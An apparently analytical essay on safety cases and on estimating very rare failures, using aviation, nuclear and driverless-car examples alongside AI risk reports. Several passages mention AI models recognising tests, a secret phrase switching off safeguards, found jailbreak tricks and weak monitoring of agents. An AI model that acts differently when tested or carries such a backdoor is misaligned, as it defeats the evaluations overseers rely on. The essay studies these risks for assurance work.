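Suppose a company runs a public chatbot with a filter that checks every answer. It wants to claim that, over the next six months, a user will ask for dangerous help with a biological weapon and get it in at most one conversation in a million. If at most 1 conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, and at most 1 request in 100 succeeds, then the rate is at most

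1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

This step is deductive. The company supports its two parts as follows, with invented figures.

| What the company measured | What it needs to be true |
|---|---|
| Staff read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and found 2 such requests (95% upper limit: 0.6 in 10,000) | At most 1 conversation in 10,000 will contain such a request |
| Hired testers made 1,000 attempts and 4 succeeded (95% upper limit: 0.9 in 100) | At most 1 real request in 100 will succeed |

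If the samples represent future use, the company can be at least 90% sure that both statements on the right are true. A real case would face dozens of defeaters, but two are enough to show how they work.

One reviewer objects that the program might send answers unchecked when the filter is overloaded. The testers never overloaded it, so their results don't address the objection. For a proof, the engineers run a model checker on the small program that releases answers, and it finds no state in which an answer goes out without the filter's approval. For a test, they disconnect the filter on the real system, and the chatbot sends nothing. The company marks this defeater as refuted.

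Another reviewer objects that somebody may find a trick the testers missed and post it online. If half of all requests then succeed, the rate becomes 1 in 20,000, 50 times the claimed limit. The company promises to detect any such trick and block it within a day. But one such day in six months would raise the average success rate it has to allow for from 0.9% to about 1.2%, over the 1% limit, even if the news doesn't lead more people to try. No theory predicts how often strangers will find tricks that hired testers missed. The defeater therefore stands, and the evidence doesn't support the claim.

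The company can now claim a higher rate, limit who may use the chatbot, or look for a different kind of argument. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments that a harm is impossible by design over arguments that it is improbable. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. The company could make a similar argument if its chatbot had never learned the relevant biology. However, Feakins and colleagues think there is too much training data for developers to remove such knowledge completely.

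If any risk remains, somebody has to accept it. British regulators use the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means its owner keeps reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues observe that if the harm were human extinction, its severity would seem infinite and even a negligible probability would look too high. They think the principle eases this problem. But a company still has to decide what is disproportionate when most of the people at risk are outsiders.

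Published cases can leave such doubts open. Barrett and colleagues examined a template for a cyber misuse case, in which a defeater challenges the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. The template doesn't specify whether anyone will resolve that doubt or accept it.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They divide a deployment into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer first argues that each subsystem on its own is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome, then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. The second argument would cover a case where one agent writes a faulty program and another installs it.

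The UK government's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024 and has since published several sketches and templates. Its alignment team also uses safety cases to organise research. Pfau (2025) explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel, some with proofs and others with experiments. One of the team's topics is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

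*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how testing and theory would fit together. It makes four main claims: the system has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the system will not become much less honest once deployed, and the application can tolerate some errors. Testers could measure the first claim, but the second needs a theory of why winning a debate requires honesty, which the sketch lists among its open problems. The sketch is a research plan that nobody could yet use to approve a product.

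*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring weaknesses. Many safety cases rest on the claim that a system is no worse than some baseline, but don't establish that the baseline is safe. Many don't specify how recent, independent or reproducible the evidence has to be. At most 10% of the studies connect the claims to monitoring after release, although a new model version or tool can invalidate the old evidence.

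Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that most safety cases for frontier AI argue a finished model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and pre-release tests are only one part of the safety argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the case before training, for example by considering which data to leave out. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) likewise proposes that safety cases cover the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model.

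Starting the case earlier would probably help, but AI developers know far less than engine designers about which decision prevents which failure. They often can't tell what a change in training has done until they test the result, so even a case begun on the first day would depend heavily on tests at the end.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published something close to a full safety case. In a 2025 pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it was laying out the existing level of risk, not making a safety case. Anthropic's much longer *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, organises its discussion of misaligned models around eight numbered claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that known misalignment will do little harm, that unnoticed misalignment that is severe and pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely,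 and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The claim about threat modelling serves as step 3, hazard analysis.

The claim that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" has four supports: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each alone justifies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate supports can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks would each catch three-quarters of badly misaligned models. If they fail independently, together they miss 1 in 16, but if the same models escape both, they miss 1 in 4. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could be a common cause of failure.

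Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports that the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the assessment also covers "Model 2", a stronger internal model that the company did not plan to release. Safety engineers want a safety case to change in this way when new evidence arrives. It is less reassuring that the earlier assessment had not led the company to expect the cybersecurity incidents.

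### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known objection to safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in regulation. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give that evidence too much weight. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the same worry about AI researchers. It also quotes Clymer, who expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. In his experience, writing a safety case draws attention to problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use.

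The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in September 2006 is a painful example of the problem Leveson described. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot-air duct, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

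Supporters of safety cases blame how this one was produced. Feakins and colleagues call such documents "paper safety" and say a safety case should come out of real risk management. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method but rename it the "risk case", so that people writing one would look for danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected the idea.

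Assurance 2.0 tries to build Leveson's advice into the method. Authors have to search for defeaters, and critics can write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. This is an improvement, but people can also raise doubts without taking them seriously. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about numerical confidence scores that authors can manipulate and about "confidence-inflating" defeaters. An author could, for example, list ten trivial doubts and refute them all. The paper recommends recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how much it could damage the argument, especially when someone dismisses the defeater.

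Good records would not have been enough for the Nimrod, because somebody also needs the independence and power to refuse. Its safety case left about 40% of the hazards marked as open and another 30% unclassified, and the aircraft kept flying. In AI, outside review is still fairly weak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument on METR's behalf, using only the internal version of the report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in the reasoning, but they have to take the evidence on trust.

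### Where the system ends

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student among the safety engineers at York, doubts that engineers can even begin a safety case for a highly capable AI system. They first have to draw a system boundary around the things the designer is responsible for. Nobody deals with some of the risks if the boundary is too narrow, and the designer has to answer for risks they can't control if it is too wide. Engineers also define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the safety claim should hold. Long argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI immediately raises the unsolved scientific problems that researchers study in agent foundations, a theoretical field concerned with what it means for something to have goals and act on them.

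The delivery robot's system boundary is roughly its casing. By contrast, an AI agent with internet access might write a program and run it on a rented computer. If the boundary includes that program, the developer has to answer for software that didn't exist when the safety case was written. If the boundary excludes it, the safety case may leave out harm that the agent caused. The operating domain is just as hard to define, because people can use such an agent for almost any task and its actions change the conditions in which it works.

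Bloomfield and Rushby concede part of this, agreeing that developers of general-purpose models don't know the environment. They suggest analysing a number of representative uses in detail. They also borrow the nuclear industry's "design basis", a set of worst-case events, such as the largest credible tsunami, that engineers commit to handling. The choice of events can be wrong, as Fukushima showed, and they admit that a list with adequate coverage may be hard to draw up for AI.

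Their better answer is to impose a boundary instead of trying to discover one. Operators keep a reactor safe without modelling every detail of the core, by holding a few measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow within limits. A bank could similarly restrict an agent to reading invoices and proposing payments of up to £500, with a separate program to enforce the limit. The boundary is then clear even if nobody understands the network inside it. This works for narrow uses, but a company that sells an agent to do anything a person can do on a computer would have to remove much of what its customers are paying for.

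## Can evidence rule out very rare failures?

A company that tests its chatbot thousands of times without getting a dangerous answer can claim only that the rate of dangerous answers is below some limit, not that it is zero. That limit depends mainly on how many tests the company ran. The worst harms require so many tests that researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate without waiting for a failure.

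### What a clean record supports

Suppose each test has the same unknown probability p of failing, and the results are independent. The probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the real rate were any higher, the tests would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

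After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a billion times a day, that rate allows 300,000 failures a day. There may be far fewer, or none, but the tests can't rule out 300,000. To support a claim of at most one dangerous answer in a hundred million conversations, a company would need 300 million clean tests. If one test failed, it would need about 470 million in total.

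*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same limit for industrial software, and a 99% limit of 4.6/n. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more tests, whereas claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the formula also requires that inputs in future use have exactly the same distribution as those in the record, and that testers detect every failure. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The maker's records leave that mode out, so a customer whose equipment occasionally sends the combination will see failures despite the clean record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software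 soon stopped working properly.

Chatbot tests can easily break these conditions. If testers make 10,000 questions by changing a few words in 100 templates, the results are not independent and may provide little more evidence than 100 tests would. If an automatic grader misses half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also breaks the condition about inputs.

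### Ten billion hours of testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli applied such limits to software that controls aircraft and reactors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Software that just meets this target would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. To support the target with 95% confidence, those copies would have to run without failure for about three times as long.

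Testers usually fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also considered whether they could predict the final failure rate from the improvement after each fix. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. But the later faults show up so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. AI developers who patch each new way round their safeguards face the same difficulty, because they fix the easiest failures to find first.

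People quote the 114 years often, but they rarely mention a later table in the same paper. The expected testing time is

(inputs per mission × time to test one input) / acceptable probability of failure.

A system that receives fewer inputs per mission has fewer chances to fail, so it can have a higher failure rate per input and still meet the same target. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected times are as follows.

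| Inputs the system receives | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli warn that these figures are optimistic. Engineers can't choose how often a flight computer needs to act, and slower systems usually do more work on each input. Somebody also has to judge whether each output is correct, which may take longer than producing it.

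Some AI systems could still belong near the bottom of the table. Suppose an AI system sets the gates of a dam once a month, and its owner accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year of a disastrous decision. The owner needs about 36 million simulated decisions with no disasters. Running them takes six weeks at a tenth of a second each, but the simulator has to produce floods as varied as the real ones.

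A public chatbot is much closer to the top. Suppose a company wants at most a 1% chance that any of a billion conversations in one day gives catastrophic help. The failure rate has to be at most 10⁻¹¹ per conversation, and showing this requires 3 × 10¹¹ tests without a failure. With 10,000 copies of the model and ten seconds per test, that takes about nine and a half years, and the company will probably have replaced the model long before then. More computers would shorten the testing, but the company would still need a grader that almost never misses a catastrophic answer.

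Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards in a row can show that a combined failure is very rare only if the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli raise this problem for systems that rely on several separately written versions of a program. Confirming independence at such low rates would take as many tests as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

### What past success predicts

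Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated what a clean record implies about the future. They started from a prior, an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test. Their prior treats every failure rate λ as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule weights each rate by e^(−λt), the probability that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging over these weights gives the probability of another s hours without failure:

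t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only even odds of lasting another year. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be 10⁻⁹, t has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different method.

The answer depends on the prior. A prior that favours low failure rates, with weights proportional to 1/√λ, raises the chance of another t hours without failure from 50% to 71%. Engineers who have strong independent reasons to think a system is almost perfect can justify much higher odds, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test. The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, which is rarely true of AI products for long.

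### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. About 96 deaths would be expected over that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support the same claim about injuries.

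A decade later, the robotaxi company Waymo has almost reached the first figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2016 study's national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over that distance, so even a record without any deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately.

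The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with an expected 58 or so for human drivers. A count that small could partly reflect luck, but even if 9 would have been typical, the reduction would still be about 85%.

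An independent study also found a benefit, though a smaller one for a broader class of crashes. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin.

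These results apply to the places and conditions where the cars drove. Analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison covers cities with little snow and leaves out motorways. It also combines many versions of the software, so the newest version has a much shorter record than the total suggests. A post in a safety engineers' email discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that an average can hide concentrations of risk, for instance if the cars injure fewer people overall but shift some of the danger onto different people.

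The record is still good evidence that the cars prevent serious injuries where they operate. But most of it became available only after Waymo had put the cars on the road, and a developer who has to rule out a pandemic can't wait for such a record. Waymo says it uses other means, including a safety case, to decide whether each version is ready.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Even when a chatbot passes a test, the results can show how close it came to failing. A model's answers vary at random, so a question it refuses on one attempt may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to measure each question's elicitation probability, which is how often the question produces the unwanted behaviour. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they try more questions.

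The method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of questions. Suppose the worst question in 100 works with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If every tenfold increase in questions halves the exponent in this way, the worst question in 10,000 will work with a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 with a probability of 10⁻¹. In this example, a company that tested 1,000 questions and found that the worst worked once in 10,000 attempts should expect a question that works one time in ten once users have asked 100,000.

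Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. They justify this with extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. They give reasons to expect one of these, the Gumbel shape.

They tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions.

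Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key piece of information. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst question would elicit such an answer in more than half of attempts.

That accuracy is enough to warn a company that a problem is coming, but it supports a claim of safety only if the company leaves a very large margin. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 questions to a billion uses requires six. They also assume that future questions resemble the test questions and that attackers don't adapt. Extrapolation also can't reveal a failure that has a different cause from those in the sample. For example, if a secret phrase switches off a model's safeguards, the ten worst ordinary questions won't show any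 sign of it.

Researchers can also make failures more common on purpose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's internal activity towards harmful answers, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's weights. Both then correct for the change with importance sampling. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

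The correction works only if the altered model can fail in all the ways the original can. Suppose the original gives harmful answers by two routes, each with a probability of one in a million, and the alteration makes the first route common but the second almost impossible. Most samples will then give an estimate of one in a million, half the true rate, with no sign that anything is missing. Occasionally a sample will include a failure by the second route, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* identifies this as a cause of highly variable or collapsed estimates, even when the altered model fails more often overall.

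### Calculating a rare probability from the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, wants to estimate how likely rare failures are by analysing the network itself. It hopes to do this with heuristic arguments, which are based on the network's actual weights rather than on rules of thumb. Gaps in these arguments are filled with default assumptions, usually that two quantities are unrelated unless somebody has found a connection. The result is a best guess that new information can raise or lower, whereas a proved bound must hold in every case its model allows.

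A verifier that tracks only ranges, for example, can't prove that subtracting one copy of an input from another always gives zero. A heuristic argument might start by treating the copies as unrelated, which would imply that the result varies even more than the input. Adding the correlation between the copies cancels this variation and makes the estimate exactly zero.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (ARC, 2024) sets out the general problem. If a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, n random samples will almost always contain no examples of it, so they can't show whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The paper studied a very simple behaviour, in which a small language model ranks one particular word, or part of a word, as the most likely to come next.

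One of ARC's methods for this task records the network's internal activity on a set of inputs. It splits each record into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand records yield a million combinations, which may include some that produce the word even if none of the original inputs did. This treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

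*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested ARC's methods on three small models, for words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. ARC had already measured the true probabilities by running more than four billion inputs through the models. Methods that searched for inputs that produce a given word often found none for the rarest words and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest words.

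Parulekar and Liu propose another method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is about the same as that of 30 steps in a row that each have a probability of one half. The method starts with many simulated states of the network, keeps those closest to producing the target word, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. Its estimates were less biased than those of ARC's recombination method but more scattered, and some were far too low. When the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, ARC's method did better because it tended to overestimate. A regulator might also prefer overestimates, which may delay a safe product, to underestimates, which may let a dangerous one through.

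ARC's strongest result so far comes from a method that doesn't use sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the known distribution of a network's inputs and calculate how each layer changes the averages, the correlations between pairs of units, and some more complicated relationships. They prove that, for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth with certain kinds of units, their best algorithm is faster than sampling at the same accuracy by a factor equal to the network's width.

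They also tried the method on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. It used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would be too few to reliably estimate probabilities below about 2 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities a hundred times lower, the method's typical error was under 30%. It beat the alternatives down to probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁸.

However, these networks had random weights and were never trained. Training creates structure that the calculation doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. They suspect that a solution would need the training history as well as the final weights. Depth is another difficulty, because the most detailed version of the method already did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that reasoning about a network's mechanism can always match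 or beat sampling if the training history is available, but they call this conjecture bold.

ARC's approach is promising because it could in principle detect a failure that no test has triggered. So far, the evidence comes from small models that choose a single word and networks that do nothing useful. Applying the approach to a claim such as "never helps to make a weapon" would also require mathematical definitions of that harm and of the inputs people will send. The estimates also get harder to check as the events get rarer. ARC needed billions of runs of a tiny model to measure probabilities near 10⁻⁹. Nobody could do the same for a large model at 10⁻¹⁵, so people would have to trust the theory behind the method.

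### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof or physical derivation can give a probability of failure far below anything that tests could measure. But Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that this figure assumes the argument is sound. Their paper, *Probing the Improbable*, discusses cases such as the suggested risk that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. As with low confidence in a safety case, the overall probability of failure also has to account for how likely failure is if the argument is flawed.

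Suppose an argument gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per use. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and in that case the failure probability is 10⁻³. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This total is a thousand times higher than the derived figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. If the engineers lower the derived figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², the total hardly changes. They would do better to check the argument again or add a safeguard that still works if the argument is wrong.

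A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not a pessimistic estimate for a complicated argument about a new technology. The published derivation of a safe following distance for self-driving cars used only school-level mechanics, yet its stated result left out a condition. A second argument for the same conclusion helps a great deal, but only if it shares no assumptions with the first.

The calculation also suggests that tests can help even when there are far too few to establish a tiny failure rate by themselves. Suppose the system in the example passes 10,000 independent tests. If the argument were flawed and the real failure rate were 10⁻³, the system would have had only a 1-in-22,000 chance of passing them all, so passing makes that possibility very unlikely. A lower failure rate would be harder to detect but would do less harm. The worst case is a rate of about 1 in 10,000, which leaves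 a total failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per use. The tests alone would support an upper limit of only 3 × 10⁻⁴.

Ladkin and Littlewood cite research that similarly combines a system's operating history with evidence that it has no faults. This is probably the best case for using proof and testing together, but it holds only if the tests can expose the flaw. If the delivery robot is tested only on dry floors, the tests won't show that its model left out wet ones, however many runs it completes without failing.

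## Does the model match the world? Proofs and calculations that failed in use

When an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, a flaw in the argument can matter far more than the risk it estimates. Some claims by engineers and mathematicians looked rigorous on paper but failed in use. Investigators have studied several of these failures closely enough to separate the reasoning from the assumptions behind it.

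### The tsunami at Fukushima

The safety of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, depended on a claim that no tsunami would rise high enough to disable its cooling. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 m above the local sea-level reference. The plant was originally designed for a tsunami height of 3.1 m, which a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. In 2002 the plant's operator, TEPCO, recalculated the height as 5.4 to 5.7 m, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. In 2009 newer maps of the sea floor raised the upper figure to 6.1 m.

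Such a calculation starts with a source, meaning an earthquake of a given place and size that moves the sea floor by a given amount. Wave physics then gives the height at the coast. In water of depth d, a tsunami travels at about √(gd), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so it crosses water 4,000 m deep at about 200 m/s. As the water gets shallower, the wave slows down and grows taller. A simple approximation is

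H₂ = H₁ × (d₁/d₂)^¼,

so a wave 1 m high in 4,000 m of water would be about 4.5 m high in 10 m of water. Engineers use more detailed equations that follow the shape of the sea floor, but an error in the source still carries through to the answer. If the sea floor moves twice as far, the wave in deep water is about twice as high.

For each stretch of ocean, the 2002 method took a source that reproduced the largest historical tsunami. The engineers then varied its position, direction and other properties, and kept the result that was worst for the plant. TEPCO said this gave, on average, twice the height of the largest historical tsunami near a site, and considered the method very conservative. But the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, points out that the standard source model included no tsunami-generating earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, because none had been recorded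 there.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured several regions together, including that one. The wave at the plant was about 13 m high, and the water around Units 1 to 4 reached 11.5 to 15.5 m above the reference level. The flood knocked out the emergency generators for those units, and three reactors melted down. The plant had several layers of protection, but the water disabled them at the same time.

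The wave physics was sound. Researchers later found a source that closely reproduces the observed waves, but this is weak evidence because they adjusted the source to fit. A better check is the Onagawa nuclear plant, farther north, where the 2002 method gave a height of 13.6 m and the 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 m. The method gave that height because the historical record included large earthquakes off that coast. The close match must have been partly luck, since nobody had expected so many regions to rupture together.

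### The warning before the wave

Some experts had doubted the assumption about the trench. In July 2002 a government research body said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along it, including off Fukushima. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated the tsunami that would result if the source of a magnitude 8.3 earthquake from farther north were off Fukushima instead. They got a height of 8.4 to 10.2 m at the water intakes, which was too low, and a flood height of 15.7 m on the south side of the main buildings, which was close to what happened. The real earthquake released about 11 times as much energy as the one they had assumed, so the close match in flood height was partly luck too.

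According to TEPCO, the managers who saw the result judged that the existing method was conservative and that there was no agreed source model for that part of the trench. They asked the civil engineers' society to study the question. One expert told the company that such an earthquake couldn't be ruled out and should be taken into account, while another said the question was difficult. A member of the government body said that the company would need positive evidence to ignore the body's opinion.

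The society's study was still under way in March 2011. Company staff had estimated that an offshore breakwater would take about four years to build, so even one approved in July 2008 would not have been finished by then. But the IAEA notes that the company took no interim measures in response to the higher estimates, and that nobody had protected the emergency generators from flooding. One generator at Unit 6 kept working, and its power helped the operators shut down Units 5 and 6 safely.

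Japanese courts have disagreed about the strength of the warning. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court called the government body's assessment "scientifically credible" and ordered former executives to pay compensation. A higher court later overturned that order, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. Newsday (2025) reports that in a separate criminal case, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two executives. It ruled that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size from the 2002 assessment, which people had not considered reliable.

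The courts had to decide whether particular people were to blame, whereas a safety engineer has to ask whether a plant should keep running for years with such a doubt unresolved and no temporary protection. In a modern safety case, the doubt would have been an unresolved defeater.

The IAEA reports that the earthquake also shook the base of Units 1 to 5 significantly more than the designers had estimated, but that there was no sign that the shaking caused notable damage to safety equipment. The designers had left generous margins for shaking but no comparable margin for flooding.

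Sometimes people falsify the inputs. The president and chairperson of Chubu Electric Power, another Japanese utility, resigned over years of manipulated earthquake safety data for two reactors, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

### The pilots Boeing expected

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on an assumption about people. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS.

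Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, meaning that it should be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. The two more serious categories, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have required stronger protection, so the classification affected every later step of the safety assessment.

Boeing based its safety assessment partly on tests with pilots in a flight simulator. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately readjust the tail to relieve the force on the controls and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure.

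In the simulator, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In real flight, a false sensor reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots in the simulator didn't face these distractions.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019 MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight with a sensor error of about 59°, and 157 people died. That crew apparently cut power to the tail motor, as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was badly out of balance. The power was apparently back on when MCAS last activated.

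A different Lion Air crew had flown the first aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. Their landing does little to support Boeing's assumption, because the captain switched the motor off only after several activations, switched it back on, and then had to switch it off again. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

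Boeing had judged several false activations to be no worse than one, because the crew would readjust the tail after each, according to an international review quoted in an engineer's blog post, Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). But if each activation moves the tail by 2 units and a distracted pilot reverses only 1.5, the tail is 2 units out of place after four activations, the same as after one activation with no correction.

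According to Satcom Guru, Boeing knew that a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, but discounted the danger because of how it expected pilots to respond. The NTSB recounts that a 2002 study by the US regulator and the industry had warned, more generally, that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The regulator's later review, FAA (2022), lists the use of a single sensor as its first safety issue and the repeated commands as its second.

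AI developers make a similar assumption when they rely on a person to approve an AI agent's actions. They might test the reviewer by planting one obvious error in an otherwise quiet session. That test would have the same weakness as Boeing's simulator tests, because a real failure may come with dozens of other alerts and a deadline.

### A Wi-Fi proof that stopped too early

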